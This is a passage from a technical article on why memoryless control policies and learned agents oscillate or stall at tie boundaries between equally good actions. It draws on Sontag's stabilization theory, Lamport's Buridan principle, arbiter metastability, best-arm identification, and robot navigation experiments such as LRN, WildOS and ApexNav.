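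At an attracting tie, the robot stays trapped despite the same noise. Its average velocity is −vx/e, towards the boundary, and once it is more than e away it always turns back. At 1,000 decisions per second, noise turns a regular oscillation one millimetre wide into an irregular one with a standard deviation of about seven millimetres, but the robot never gets more than one step outside the noisy zone. It could escape only if the errors were large enough to carry it past the next repelling tie.

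The short escape times depend on errors that are independent of the robot's position. If an opponent instead chooses each error, within the same limits of ±0.1 metres, it can make the robot's sensor report a position on the left whenever the robot is slightly to the right of the boundary, and vice versa. The robot then turns back at every decision and stays near the middle indefinitely, because the errors have turned a repelling tie into an attracting one. A constant error of 0.1 metres only shifts the boundary, and the robot leaves the shifted tie as usual.

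### Why an obstacle forces a jump

It is often impossible to remove the abrupt change that causes trouble at the tie boundary and let the robot's behaviour vary smoothly with its position. *Stability and Stabilization* (Sontag, 1999), a survey of the mathematics of control, explains why, using the example of a dog that wants to reach a cat sitting still behind an obstacle. The dog chooses its direction from its current position alone. From some places it should pass the obstacle on the left and from others on the right, so somewhere its direction has to jump.

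Joining the two ends of the corridor to form a ring, with a single target at the bottom where they meet, gives a simple proof of why a smooth rule fails. An agent on the right half of the ring should go clockwise, and one on the left half should go anticlockwise. If the agent's velocity varies continuously with its position, it must be zero at some point away from the target, and the agent stops there.

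A rule that instead sends the agent clockwise from everywhere has no tie, but a small push past the target would send it all the way round again. Sontag excludes such rules by requiring that an agent that starts near the target stays near it. A theorem by John Milnor gives the general result for the dog. If a continuous rule reliably brings an agent to a target, the set of starting points from which it works cannot have a hole in it. The floor around an obstacle has a hole, so a rule that works from everywhere on that floor must have a jump, though the designer can choose where.

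The same problem can occur on an open floor. A shopping cart can roll forwards and turn, but its back wheels stop it from sliding sideways, so it has to turn clockwise or anticlockwise before it can reach a spot directly beside it. Sontag describes such restrictions on movement as virtual obstacles, and uses a theorem by Roger Brockett to show that no continuous memoryless rule can reliably bring the cart to a chosen position and orientation.

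A network that outputs a steering angle or a motor speed is usually a continuous function of its input. A continuous network without memory cannot solve these tasks from every starting point, however well it is trained. A network that scores a list of actions and picks the one with the highest score can switch abruptly between actions, but this makes it sensitive to noise.

### Which memoryless rules tolerate noise?

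On the ring, the rule "clockwise on the right half, anticlockwise on the left" has a repelling tie at the top. If the agent is slightly left of the top but its sensor wrongly shows it on the right, it moves clockwise, back towards the top. If the errors consistently put it on the wrong side, it jitters around the top and never descends. Control engineers call this *chattering*. The earlier account of policy oscillation used the same word for flips during training.

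Sontag gives an exact condition for when a memoryless rule can avoid this. The condition uses a *control-Lyapunov function*, which works like a height above the target. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit with distance from the target. From every other point, at least one action lowers it. If an agent can be steered to the target from everywhere in a reasonably controlled way, a continuous function of this kind exists, but it may have sharp ridges. A memoryless rule that tolerates small measurement errors, however often it makes decisions, exists if and only if there is such a function with no ridges, meaning that its slope varies continuously.

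The condition works because it limits the effect of small errors in position. An agent chooses the action that leads downhill from its estimated position. If the slope varies continuously, the slope at its true position is nearly the same, so the action leads downhill from there too. At a sharp ridge, the downhill direction on one side is uphill on the other, so a tiny error can make the agent choose an action that leads uphill.

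On the ring, the distance to the target is a valid height function, with a sharp ridge at the top, where the tie is. Rounding off the ridge would make the slope zero at the highest point, so no action would lower the height at a definite rate there. In the corridor, the distance to the nearest reward has the same kind of ridge at the tie between the two ends.

The rule is sensitive to noise where two good routes lead in opposite directions, because the height function has a ridge between them. The jump in the rule does not itself cause this sensitivity. Sontag gives a three-dimensional example where no continuous rule works, but the squared distance to the target is a smooth height function and a discontinuous rule can cope with small errors.

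The theorem's guarantee also holds for every possible sequence of small errors, including one that an opponent chooses. Ordinary errors can be much easier to handle. The robot with random noise escaped in well under a second on average, even though its track has the same kind of ridge, which means no memoryless rule could satisfy Sontag's condition there.

*Flow Stability of Patchy Vector Fields and Robust Feedback Stabilization* (Ancona and Bressan, 2001) proves a guarantee for errors that change little over time. It builds a discontinuous rule from overlapping regions, or patches, each with its own smooth rule and a fixed rank. Where patches overlap, the rule of the highest-ranked patch applies. At the edge of every patch, its own rule must point strictly inwards. On the track, "go left" could cover the whole middle, with "go right" as a higher-ranked patch for x > 0. At the boundary, "go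 right" leads into its own patch, so this repelling tie is allowed. An attracting tie would need a rule for x > 0 that points left, out of its patch, which the definition forbids.

Without errors, an agent under such a rule can only move to patches of higher rank, so it cannot switch back and forth. Ancona and Bressan show that this behaviour survives, apart from brief lapses, if the total variation of the errors is small enough. Total variation is the sum of the sizes of all changes in the error over time. Every path with errors then stays close to some path without them, though not necessarily the one the designer intended from that starting point. Near a tie, a small error may send the agent to the other target, but it still arrives.

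A sensor whose error drifts slowly by a few millimetres could meet this condition, but the random noise in the earlier calculation does not. Two successive errors between −0.1 and 0.1 metres differ by 0.067 metres on average, so at 1,000 decisions per second their total variation is about 67 metres every second. The guarantee doesn't apply to that noise, although the robot usually escapes quickly.

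### Deciding neither too slowly nor too often

An opponent who controls the errors can hold the robot at the tie only if the robot looks again before it has moved far. Committing to each action for longer prevents this, because from any point less than e from the boundary, a step of length 2e in either direction takes the robot out of the noisy zone. With e = 0.1 metres and v = 1 metre per second, a robot that decides every 0.2 seconds escapes in one step, whatever the errors are. It may head for the wrong target, but the two are equally good.

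Sontag proves a general version of this result for any task in which the target can be reached from every starting point in the controlled way described above. For each set of starting points and each desired accuracy, there is a memoryless rule that brings the agent close to the target, provided that the time between decisions is short enough for the agent to correct its course and long enough that the measurement error is at most a fixed multiple of the shortest interval between decisions.

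While the agent holds an action, its height above the target falls roughly in proportion to the holding time. A small measurement error can raise the height by an amount that depends on the size of the error. The lower limit on the holding time ensures that the fall outweighs the rise, so the agent makes progress even when it chose the action for the wrong position. The upper limit keeps the agent from running past the point where it should have turned or stopped.

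Suppose the robot's episode ends only if it is within r metres of a charging point at the moment of a decision. Steps longer than 2r could carry it right over the charging point, so the interval h must satisfy

2e/v ≤ h ≤ 2r/v.

With r = 0.3 metres, any interval between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds works. If r is smaller than e, no fixed interval avoids both dangers, and the robot would have to hold its action for longer near the tie than near the target.

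The robot's choice of action still depends only on its latest observation, but something has to maintain that action until the next decision. Sontag also describes controllers with memory that compare their predicted and measured positions and reset when the two differ substantially. A later section covers hysteresis and minimum commitment times in trained agents, including their drawbacks.

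## Does Lamport's principle apply to a learned policy?

The closer a robot with a noisy sensor starts to a repelling tie, the longer it takes to leave, and if it decides often enough, its escape time has no upper limit. According to Buridan's principle, the time any machine takes to make a discrete decision about a continuous input also has no upper limit. If this holds for trained networks, training cannot guarantee that an agent settles on a target by a deadline.

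### The proof

The donkey starts at position x on a line, with one bale at 0 and the other at 1. Let A_t(x) be its position t seconds later, and assume that it stays at a bale once it gets there. Lamport's proof has three steps.

1. A donkey that starts at a bale is still there at time t, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1.
2. The donkey is a physical system, and physical systems are continuous. A small enough change in its starting position makes as little difference as one likes to its position at time t.
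3. A continuous function that equals 0 at one end and 1 at the other takes every value in between. From some starting positions, the donkey is therefore still between the bales at time t, and by continuity these positions fill a whole interval.

The time t can be arbitrarily long, including longer than the donkey can survive without food. The proof doesn't require equal bales either. Making one bale bigger would shift the range of starting positions from which the donkey starves, but wouldn't remove it.

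The same argument applies to a car at a railway crossing. Suppose a train reaches the crossing at time 0. A car that reaches the stop sign long before then is on the far side at time 0, and one that arrives after the train is still on the near side. If the car's position at time 0 depends continuously on its arrival time, some arrival times leave it on the track, and these times also fill an interval because the track has a width. A crossing gate can make this less likely but cannot rule it out, because the gate might come down on the car of a hesitating driver and slow it enough that it is on the track when the train arrives.

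*On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017), which a journal had rejected in 1976, argues that continuity applies even to devices that can only end up in one of two states, if one considers their whole behaviour over time. One such device is the flip-flop, a circuit that stores a 0 or a 1. Lamport recalls that engineers in the 1970s thought continuity could not apply to it because its stable states are discrete. But two almost identical inputs can produce outputs that stay close for a long time before separating. The final states differ completely, yet over any fixed period the behaviour still varies continuously with the input.

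Lamport and Palais's general proof considers all the outputs that show a decision by some time r. These fall into separate groups, such as "left" and "right", with no gradual change leading from one group to the other. Any input can be changed gradually into any other, but a continuous device's output cannot jump between the groups as this happens, so some input must leave the device undecided at time r. They note that continuity follows from fairly natural assumptions if ordinary differential equations describe the device, but they know of no general result for partial differential equations.

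### Ways out that fail

People who hear of the principle often suggest a special action for hard cases. For example, a driver who cannot decide whether to cross could stop. Lamport replies that the driver then has to decide whether the case is hard, and that decision has its own boundary. He gives the related example of a 2008 newspaper article that proposed settling very close elections by coin toss, which would presumably lead lawyers to argue about whether the count was close enough for one.

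Another common suggestion is that noise would break the tie, as tiny vibrations tip a ball off a knife edge. Lamport accepts that noise makes it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose, but it could still starve by accident, because a vibration can also keep a falling ball up. Mathematically, noise is one more input, so for any given pattern of vibrations, some starting position still leaves the ball balanced at time t. This reply defends only the claim that starvation is possible, and the probability could be tiny.

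Quantum mechanics seems to offer a more promising way around Lamport's principle, because measuring an electron's spin gives one of two results and nothing in between. Lamport has no general argument against this, but he describes one quantum device that can still fail to decide in time. The device sends an electron past a magnet, which deflects it towards one of two detectors. To give an answer within a fixed time, the device must confine the electron to a limited region at the start. By the uncertainty principle, the electron's speed then has no upper limit, so there is a small chance that it flies past the magnet too fast to reach either detector.

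### Ways out that work

The principle rules out a decision that is discrete, depends on a continuous input and always meets a deadline. Giving up any one of these requirements avoids the problem. A computer can give up the deadline by waiting until a circuit has decided before it starts the next instruction. Someone who cannot choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can give up discreteness by having half of each. A driver at a railway crossing can ignore the input by always waiting for the train to pass, although this would be absurd an hour before the train is due.

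Stopping can also prevent a disaster without ending the indecision. Lamport imagines a car heading for a tree in the middle of the road. If the car keeps its speed, some starting positions lead into the tree. The driver can avoid this by slowing down more the closer the car's path comes to the tree, and stopping short of it if necessary. The driver may then remain undecided, but never hits the tree. This is possible because the car moves in two dimensions. If many cars set off side by side, a line through their later positions can bend around the front of the tree without touching it.

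An aeroplane that cannot stop as it approaches a balloon will hit it from some starting position, even if the pilot can climb, dive or choose from a continuous range of other directions. From a large ring of starting positions, the plane would pass safely above, below, left or right of the balloon, and the points where these flights pass the balloon form a loop around it. If the ring shrinks to a single point, the loop must shrink to a point too, and it has to cross the balloon on the way.

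### How engineers live with the problem

Computer engineers meet the problem in the *arbiter*, a circuit that makes a discrete decision from a continuous input, such as deciding which of two signals arrived first. If the signals arrive almost together, either answer is acceptable, but the circuit has to give one. If it hasn't decided in time, it may output a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which one part of the computer reads as 0 and another as 1.

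Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, explains how such a circuit leaves the undecided state. Two halves of the circuit amplify the voltage difference between them, so a difference that starts at V₀ grows as V₀·e^(t/τ), where τ is a time constant of the circuit. The circuit has decided when the difference reaches a threshold V₁, which takes

τ · ln(V₁/V₀).

This time is infinite if V₀ is exactly zero, as the proof requires. But the circuit would have to start extremely close to zero to take even a moderately long time to decide. If it is undecided now, the chance that it is still undecided t seconds later is e^(−t/τ).

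In one of Ginosar's examples, τ is ten trillionths of a second and the circuit becomes undecided two million times a second. With one nanosecond to settle, it fails on average once in 4 × 10^29 years. In another example, low voltage and high temperature make τ ten times longer, and the average time between failures is about a minute. Waiting three clock cycles instead of one raises that average to 1,000 years. Engineers cannot guarantee a decision, so they wait long enough to make failure negligible.

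The same limit may apply to people. Lamport describes a psychology paper on how long people took to choose between two nearly equal alternatives. The paper's theoretical formula went to infinity when the alternatives were equal, and the data fitted it perfectly, but the author drew a curve with a finite peak and never mentioned the infinity. If nobody can guarantee a decision in time, it seems harder to blame a driver for failing to choose than for choosing badly. But the principle cannot show that indecision caused any particular accident, and Lamport considers it an open question whether indecision has ever caused one.

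### A network that outputs a steering angle

The proof applies most directly to a network with a continuous output. If a small change in position changes the steering angle only slightly, the car's path varies continuously with its starting point. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a vehicle that must get past an obstacle to a goal, using a policy whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. If such a policy passes on the right from some starting points and on the left from others, it will collide from at least one starting point. It can avoid collisions by always passing on the same side, but some detours are then longer than necessary, which reduces its reward.

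Suppose a car is two seconds from a tree and will hit it if the car is within a metre of the tree's centre line when it arrives. The network steers away from the line at a sideways speed of k·y, where y is the car's distance from the line. This distance grows as e^(kt), so the car crashes if it starts within e^(−2k) metres of the line. The strip of starting points that lead to a crash is 27 centimetres wide with k = 1 per second and 5 millimetres wide with k = 3. Training can make the response steeper and the strip narrower, but no finite k removes it. Rounding in the computer doesn't remove it either, because the rounding steps are far smaller than the tree.

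*Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018) found such a failure in a network that predicted flight paths for a quadcopter near a ball-shaped obstacle. As the starting point shifted, the best path switched from above the ball to below it. Near the switch, the network predicted a path that hit the ball. A *mixture of experts*, which chooses between several networks, reproduced the switch, although its paths still grazed the ball.

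Some controllers represent the decision itself as a continuous quantity. In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026), each robot carries a decision variable z that changes according to

τ_z · dz/dt = −ρ_z·z + tanh(u·h).

Here h is an input that depends on how the robots are moving, u is the robot's level of attention, and τ_z and ρ_z are constants. Attention increases with z², so a slight preference strengthens itself. If h stayed at exactly zero, z would shrink towards zero and the robot would never form a preference. But h is extremely unlikely to stay at exactly zero in a moving crowd, so these robots can be free of deadlock in practice. This is weaker than a time limit that holds from every starting position.

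### A network that picks from a list

A greedy policy on a digital computer doesn't take longer to choose when two actions are nearly tied. The network performs the same number of operations for every input, and comparing 0.9706 with 0.9705 takes no longer than comparing 1 with 0. If the two numbers are equal, the program takes the first action in its list. This seems to be the kind of special rule that Lamport rejects, but it works here because two stored numbers are either equal or not.

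Lamport's proof fails for this policy because the policy's input is not continuous. A camera or position sensor delivers one of a finite number of readings, and the computer can process any of them in a fixed time. Lamport gives the same explanation for why digital computers are possible. When a computer tests a bit in its memory, the voltage is in the range for 0 or the range for 1, not in between.

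The continuous decision has moved to the sensor, where a circuit has to convert a voltage into a number. Analog Devices' *Demystifying the Conversion Error Rate of High Speed ADCs* (2014) explains that these converters compare the voltage with a series of reference levels. If the voltage is almost exactly at one of them, the comparison may not finish in time, and the converter can output a badly wrong number. Very fast converters have typically made at least one error in 10,000 samples, but the company reports less than one in 10^15 for a newer chip. At that rate, a robot taking 1,000 readings a second would get one bad reading in about 30,000 years. That reading would still arrive on time, so the policy would choose an action on schedule.

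A digital greedy policy can therefore be indecisive only by choosing a series of conflicting actions. It chooses each action in a fixed time, but walking to a reward takes many actions, and nothing in the computer limits how often the agent reverses direction. The agent that shuttles between cells 4 and 5 of the corridor never reaches a reward, even though it chooses each action promptly.

This agent dithers in a loop because its value estimates are wrong, not because continuity forces it to. Lamport's proof neither implies nor rules out such a loop. The same is true of a loop caused by hidden state.

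### What noise changes

Measurement noise makes the robot's average velocity continuous again, so it changes gradually across the noisy zone instead of jumping at the boundary. A softmax policy does the same even with a perfect sensor, because its probabilities change smoothly with the scores.

The robot then behaves much like an arbiter. The escape time of its average path is (e/v)·ln(e/|x₀|), where e is the largest sensor error and v is the speed. This has the same form as the escape time of Ginosar's circuit, with e/v in place of the circuit's time constant τ. For the robot, e/v was a tenth of a second, ten billion times longer than τ in the reliable example.

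A robot that starts exactly on a repelling tie still gets away, after 0.33 seconds on average at 1,000 decisions per second. No deadline guarantees that it will have escaped, because a series of errors can always bring it back. But the chance that it is still in the noisy zone falls quickly, from about one in 2,000 after one second to about one in 40 million after two.

A robot at an attracting tie gets no such benefit from waiting, and a vehicle about to reach an obstacle may not have time to wait. In *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022), covered in a later section, a trained vehicle that started on the centre line crashed into an obstacle when its position readings were slightly noisy.

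### Agents that deliberate until they are confident

An agent can also wait to choose until it is confident which action is better. It might simulate each action many times, average the results, and act once one average is clearly higher. Such an agent takes longer near a tie, even on a digital computer.

Statisticians call this problem *best-arm identification*, after the arms of slot machines with different average payouts. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved how many samples it takes at least. Suppose there are two actions, each simulation gives a normally distributed result with standard deviation σ, and the agent must pick the better action with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whatever the true values are. It then needs an average of at least

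(8σ²/gap²) · ln(1/(2.4δ))

simulations in total. The gap appears squared because averaging reduces errors slowly. The error in an average of n results is about σ/√n, so an agent that wants to detect a gap half as large needs four times as many results.

If the two actions are exactly equal, the agent almost certainly never stops. Garivier and Kaufmann (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Sequential Tests for Overlapping Hypotheses*, argue that a demand for the single best action is therefore not a well-posed problem. A more sensible demand is for any action whose value is within ε of the best. For two actions and a small δ, the best methods then need about

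8σ²/(gap + ε)² · ln(1/δ)

simulations on average. This is never more than 8σ²/ε² · ln(1/δ), even at an exact tie.

The table applies the second formula to position 4 of the corridor at a discount factor of 0.99 per second. Each simulation has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent may be wrong one time in 1,000.

| Time between decisions | Action gap | Simulations to find the best action | Simulations to find one within 0.01 of the best |
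|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.0193 | 1,500 | 640 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.0019 | 150,000 | 3,900 |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.0002 | 15 million | 5,300 |
| Any (exact tie) | 0 | never stops | 5,500 |

When the time between decisions falls by a factor of ten, an agent that must find the best action needs 100 times as many simulations and has a tenth of the time to run them. A tolerance of 0.01 keeps the number below about 5,500. At intervals of 0.1 seconds or less, the gap between the two actions' values is smaller than this tolerance, so the agent may choose either one. Either choice is harmless in a single decision, but an agent that uses the same tolerance at every step may turn back repeatedly. To prevent this, it would have to shrink the tolerance along with the time step, or choose a target once and stick to it.

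### Why deliberation has a different limit

Lamport's objection to special rules does not apply to the tolerance, because the agent never has to decide whether the gap is smaller than ε. It tests the claims "left is at most ε worse than right" and "right is at most ε worse than left", and stops as soon as the evidence for either is strong enough. Near a tie both claims are true, so the agent can stop on either one without knowing that the actions are nearly tied.

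The same kind of overlap doesn't help the arbiter that Lamport and Palais analyse, which is allowed to give either answer when two signals arrive close together but can still fail to give one. The arbiter has all the information it needs but may be slow to turn a continuous voltage into a discrete output. The deliberating agent can easily produce an output, but is slow because it lacks information. If its simulations were free of noise, it could choose after simulating each action once, whereas a noiseless arbiter would still be undecided for some inputs.

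The statistical limit also allows a strict deadline, as long as the agent accepts some errors. Suppose the agent in the table runs exactly 500 simulations of each action and then takes the one with the higher average. With one second between decisions, it picks the worse action about 0.1 percent of the time. With a tenth of a second between decisions, it does so about 38 percent of the time, but the worse action's value is only 0.0019 lower. The agent can always meet this deadline because it counts simulations in whole numbers. An analogue machine with a deadline would have to make a discrete decision when time ran out, which brings back the original problem.

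### What the principle leaves open

The proof shows that some starting positions leave a continuous machine undecided, but not how common they are. Suppose the donkey's distance from the middle doubles every second. The positions that leave it still undecided make up about a thousandth of the line after 10 seconds and less than one part in 10^18 after a minute. This would explain why donkeys aren't found starved between bales of hay. Lamport says no one knows whether a driver's indecision at a railway crossing causes an accident once in an eon or once a year.

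No experiment could prove that a decision time is unbounded. An arbiter that hasn't decided after a week might still always decide within a year. Engineers can, however, observe that a normally fast device is sometimes very slow. Lamport mentions that a cleverly designed test circuit can make an arbiter that usually decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds.

Estimates of how rarely indecision occurs usually assume that starting positions are scattered at random. This assumption can be badly wrong for a learned policy. If a designer starts every episode in the middle of a symmetrical corridor, the agent always starts at a tie. An attracting tie is worse, because the policy moves the agent to the boundary from some distance away and keeps it there.

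The principle also doesn't imply that an undecided agent will stand still. It implies only that the donkey is somewhere between the bales at time t, possibly walking back and forth. An agent will freeze only if waiting is one of its options and looks better than moving.

*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes how this can happen in a robot that replans its route at every step. Its two possible first moves score almost equally, and setting off carries a small penalty. Each time the robot plans, waiting one more step scores slightly better than committing to either move, so it never moves.

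A version of this in the corridor shows that the tie is not essential. Suppose an agent may wait, and setting off carries a penalty c. At γ = 0.99, waiting one step in cell 5 reduces the value of the reward by only 0.0096. An agent that plans correctly counts the penalty whether it sets off now or later, so it sets off at once. But if its planner subtracts c for setting off now and omits it from the plan to set off at the next step, waiting looks better whenever c is above 0.0096, and will look just as good at the next step. In cell 1, which is next to a reward and far from any tie, the same mistake keeps the agent waiting if c is above 0.01.

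## What happens when trained robots and game agents meet a tie?

A direct way to test a trained policy at a tie is to start it exactly on the boundary and add a little noise to its readings. *Hysteresis-Based RL*, by Jan de Priester, Ricardo Sanfelice and Nathan van de Wouw, does this in two simulated tasks, each with two equally good routes to the target.

### Starting on the boundary

In the first task, a point moves round a circle of radius 1 towards a target. The policy sets the point's speed, up to one radian per second in either direction, and the reward falls as the angle between the point and the target grows. After training with PPO, the policy sent the point clockwise from one half of the circle and anticlockwise from the other. The tie lies directly opposite the target and is repelling, because the policy moves the point away from it on either side.

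The researchers then ran the policy for four seconds from three starting points, with noise of magnitude 0.1 in the measured position. It reached the target from the points on either side of the tie, but when it started at the tie itself, it got stuck nearby. Travelling half the circle takes 3.1 seconds at full speed, so the policy would have reached the target in time if it had picked either direction at once and kept to it.

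In the second task, a vehicle drives forward at constant speed towards a target with an obstacle in the way. A policy trained with DQN chooses among five sideways speeds, and it learned to pass the obstacle on whichever side the vehicle already was. The vehicle got past when it started 0.15 to the left or right of the centre line, but it drove into the obstacle when it started on the line with noise of 0.1 in its measured sideways position. Because the vehicle can't slow down, it has to move to one side before it reaches the obstacle, whereas the point on the circle has no such deadline.

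These runs show that the failure can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. The starting points on either side of the tie were all more than 0.1 away from it, so an error of that size could not put the first reading on the wrong side. Only one run per task therefore began where noise could reverse the choice, and both of those runs failed. A later comparison used five starting points per task and again gave no success rates.

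The stall on the circle also lasted longer than ordinary noise would explain. The earlier calculation gave an agent moving at this speed, with independent random errors of this size, about one chance in 40 million of still being near the tie after two seconds. De Priester and colleagues report the size of their noise but not how they generated it. If the errors kept placing the point on the wrong side of the tie, as errors chosen by an opponent would, the point would stay where it was. The network may also be partly responsible. Its average output is continuous and must pass through zero where the direction changes, so the point moves slowly there.

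### Two policies and a stored mode

Their remedy is to train two further policies and remember which one is in charge. It works as follows.

1. Find the tie boundary of the trained policy and divide the states there into two regions.
2. Extend each region past the boundary, so that the two overlap. To decide how far, simulate the system backwards in time from the boundary for a set period, which was half a second on the circle.
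3. Continue training a separate copy of the policy on each extended region. On the circle, one copy learns only to go clockwise and the other only to go anticlockwise.
4. Store a value q, either 0 or 1, that records which copy is in control. Change it only when the reading leaves that copy's region.

On the circle, with the target at angle 0, the clockwise policy covers angles from 0 to 1.13π and the anticlockwise policy covers 0.87π to 2π, so they overlap by about 47 degrees. The tie is 23 degrees from the nearest angle where the controller would switch policies, and the noise is only about 6 degrees, so no single error can cause a switch. The controller is no longer memoryless, because the same reading in the overlap can lead to either direction, depending on q.

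De Priester and colleagues compared the new controllers with the original policies under the same noise signal, from five starting points per task and with both initial values of q. The original policies again stalled on the circle and hit the obstacle, while the new controllers reached the target from the same starting points. Near the tie, the initial value of q determined which way they went.

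The paper's condition for this to work, that the overlap be wider than the magnitude of the noise, may be too weak. If errors of up to 0.1 can occur in both directions, two successive readings from the same spot can differ by 0.2, so q could still switch back and forth if the overlap is narrower than that. The circle's overlap of 0.82 radians is wide enough by either standard, but for the obstacle task the paper shows only that the overlap is at least 0.11.

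The method also requires a boundary that divides the states so that an agent starting on one side stays there. De Priester and colleagues expect such boundaries mainly in tasks with symmetrical rewards. They argue that the second round of training is no more demanding than the first, because both copies start from a trained policy and neither has to learn an abrupt change of direction.

### A robot that follows the best opening in view

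A robot outdoors will seldom start on an exact tie, but its scores change with every camera image. Schmittle, Baijal and colleagues (2025) built a system in *Long Range Navigator (LRN)* that looks for distant openings, such as a gap in a line of trees. A network marks the parts of each image that look like openings, and a program adds up the marks within each five-degree slice of heading. The program then favours slices that point towards the goal and sends the robot in the direction with the highest score. The system repeats this process four times a second.

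LRN has two features meant to keep the heading steady. Each slice's score is a running average in which the newest image counts for only 10 percent, and headings close to the previous one get a bonus, so LRN is not strictly memoryless. But Schmittle and colleagues report that these features do not completely stop the robot from switching back and forth between two very different directions when their scores fluctuate slightly.

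The settings for Spot, a four-legged robot, suggest why. A heading 90 degrees from the last one keeps 72 percent of its score, so its initial score has to be 40 percent higher for it to be chosen. A heading 30 degrees away needs a lead of only 4 percent.

LRN also discards weak openings, so a slight change in a score can have a large effect. If a slice's raw score is below a threshold, the program sets it to zero, then rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose the robot can see only two openings, equally promising and at right angles to each other, and is walking towards one of them. If that opening's raw score dips just below the threshold in two successive images, which takes half a second, the robot turns towards the other opening. It then keeps to the new heading until the second opening's score dips in the same way.

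In a test of different thresholds, the highest setting produced an extreme version of this. Almost nothing counted as an opening, and the robot alternated between heading straight for the goal and turning toward the occasional opening.

The switching did not stop Spot from reaching its goals. Schmittle and colleagues ran LRN and three other methods five times each on three courses. LRN never needed human help, while each of the others did at some point. But in an open field with a wall of bushes across the direct route, Spot walked further with LRN and two other learned systems than with a simple rule of heading for the goal, because it changed direction more often.

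Near-equal scores only partly explain this wandering. LRN doesn't estimate distance, so it can rate a far opening as highly as a near one at the same angle from the goal. The results include the distance walked but not the number of reversals, so they don't show how much extra distance each cause added.

### A dead end

In field tests, Shah, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a stronger failure of LRN, which they report in *WildOS*. Their system, also called WildOS, uses camera images to judge openings too, but it keeps a map of where the robot has been and of the unexplored places at the edge of the known area, called *frontiers*. For the comparison, the researchers replaced LRN's detector with their own so that both systems would judge openings from the same predictions.

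The robot started at a fork in front of a fence. The left-hand trail was shorter and better aligned with the goal, but a parked car blocked it further along. Both systems first went left. When WildOS reached the car, it turned back and took the other trail. LRN detected no openings at the car, turned left and right, and eventually walked back to the fork. There its left camera picked up the opening to the blocked trail, and it chose that trail again. It repeated this until someone intervened.

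The researchers ran each system three times. If the robot stayed within a ten-metre radius for more than a minute without getting closer to the goal, an operator moved it about five metres along the trail it had failed to take.

| System | Runs | Interventions | Average distance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRN | 3 | 3 | 439 m | 791 s |
| WildOS | 3 | 0 | 346 m | 637 s |

LRN needed the operator's help once in every run and would not have arrived without it. The averages include the assisted part of each run, so they understate the difference.

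Shah and colleagues call LRN memoryless and describe its behaviour as oscillation, but the loop between the fork and the car doesn't require a near-tie. If the left-hand trail always looks clearly better from the fork, steady scores would produce the same loop. The robot lacks a record that it has already tried that trail. This is a case of hidden state, because the fork looks the same before and after the robot has found the car, and remembering the last heading doesn't solve that problem.

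The turning left and right in front of the car may have come from a real tie, since with no opening in view, little favoured one heading over another. The published results do not include the scores at that moment.

A second test, with two fences and a corridor between them, gives better evidence of a near-tie. LRN first chose the opening on the right and later switched to the one on the left, which Shah and colleagues attribute to varying scores. Over three runs it walked 151 metres on average, compared with 117 for WildOS and 127 for a version that used the map but not the camera-based assessment of openings. But the 95 percent confidence interval for LRN's average is plus or minus 70 metres, so the extra distance is only a rough estimate.

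Some of LRN's extra distance also came from a wrong estimate, which a steadier choice would not have fixed. Beyond the corridor the robot met three openings, and in two of the three runs it walked past the one that led directly to the goal. LRN adds up the scores of all the pixels in a slice of the image, so an opening that looks small gets a low total.

### Remembering places is not the same as keeping to a choice

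WildOS can oscillate too. Shah and colleagues report that in large, complex areas, such as long trails with several narrow exits, promising frontiers can lie far apart, and small fluctuations in their scores occasionally send the robot back and forth between regions. The map records where the robot has been, but the planner doesn't commit the robot to the frontier it last chose.

The planner's cost formula shows how a small fluctuation can have such a large effect. For each frontier, the cost of reaching the goal through it is roughly

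distance to the frontier + z(s) × distance from the frontier to the goal,

where s is the frontier's score, between 0 and 1, and z(s) = 1 − 20·ln(s). If the score drops by 2 percent, z rises by 0.4. With the goal 50 metres beyond the frontier, the cost rises by 20 metres. A 10 percent drop adds 105 metres. The robot could be almost at a frontier and still find it worthwhile, by this formula, to walk back to another one.

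The timing of the updates could make this worse. WildOS rescores a frontier only when the robot is closer to it than at the last scoring, so any drop in the score comes while the robot is approaching. The same happened with the earlier warehouse robot, whose boxes looked less valuable up close. In WildOS, though, the lower score stays on the map when the robot walks away, which should limit the number of reversals.

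For Shah and colleagues, a better planner would commit to a region until the robot has fully explored it.

### Does turning back make searches fail?

Field tests with three runs can show that oscillation occurs, but measuring its effect on performance takes many more runs, which simulated searches provide. In these searches, a robot has to find an object such as a toilet or a bed in an unfamiliar building, and many systems score each frontier by how likely the object seems to be in that direction. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) warn in *ApexNav* that always going to the highest-scoring frontier can cause oscillation and backtracking, especially when scores are similar.

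If the best score is more than 10 percent above the average and the scores are sufficiently spread out, their system picks out the high-scoring frontiers, computes the shortest tour that visits all of them, and goes to the first one on that tour. Otherwise, it treats the scores as similar, ignores them, and goes to the nearest frontier.

Going to the nearest frontier is a good way to leave a tie, because each step towards the frontier makes it nearer. The tie is therefore repelling, in the sense used earlier. The tour should have a similar effect, since it also accounts for walking distance. A score from a camera image may not, because it can fall as the robot approaches.

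Zhang and colleagues tested several combinations of these rules on 1,000 searches in 36 simulated scenes. The efficiency score in the table counts a failure as zero and reduces the credit for a success if the robot took a longer path than necessary.

| Rule when scores differ clearly | Rule when scores are similar | Success | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Highest score | 72.9% | 36.1 |
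| Tour | Tour of high-scoring frontiers | 74.5% | 37.0 |
| Nearest | Nearest | 73.8% | 36.4 |
| Highest score | Nearest | 74.8% | 37.7 |
| Tour | Nearest | 76.2% | 38.0 |

Replacing the highest-score rule with a tour raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points when the robot used one rule throughout, and by 1.4 points when it went to the nearest frontier if scores were similar. These differences are small, since two independent sets of 1,000 searches would often differ by 2 points by chance, although using the same searches for every rule makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

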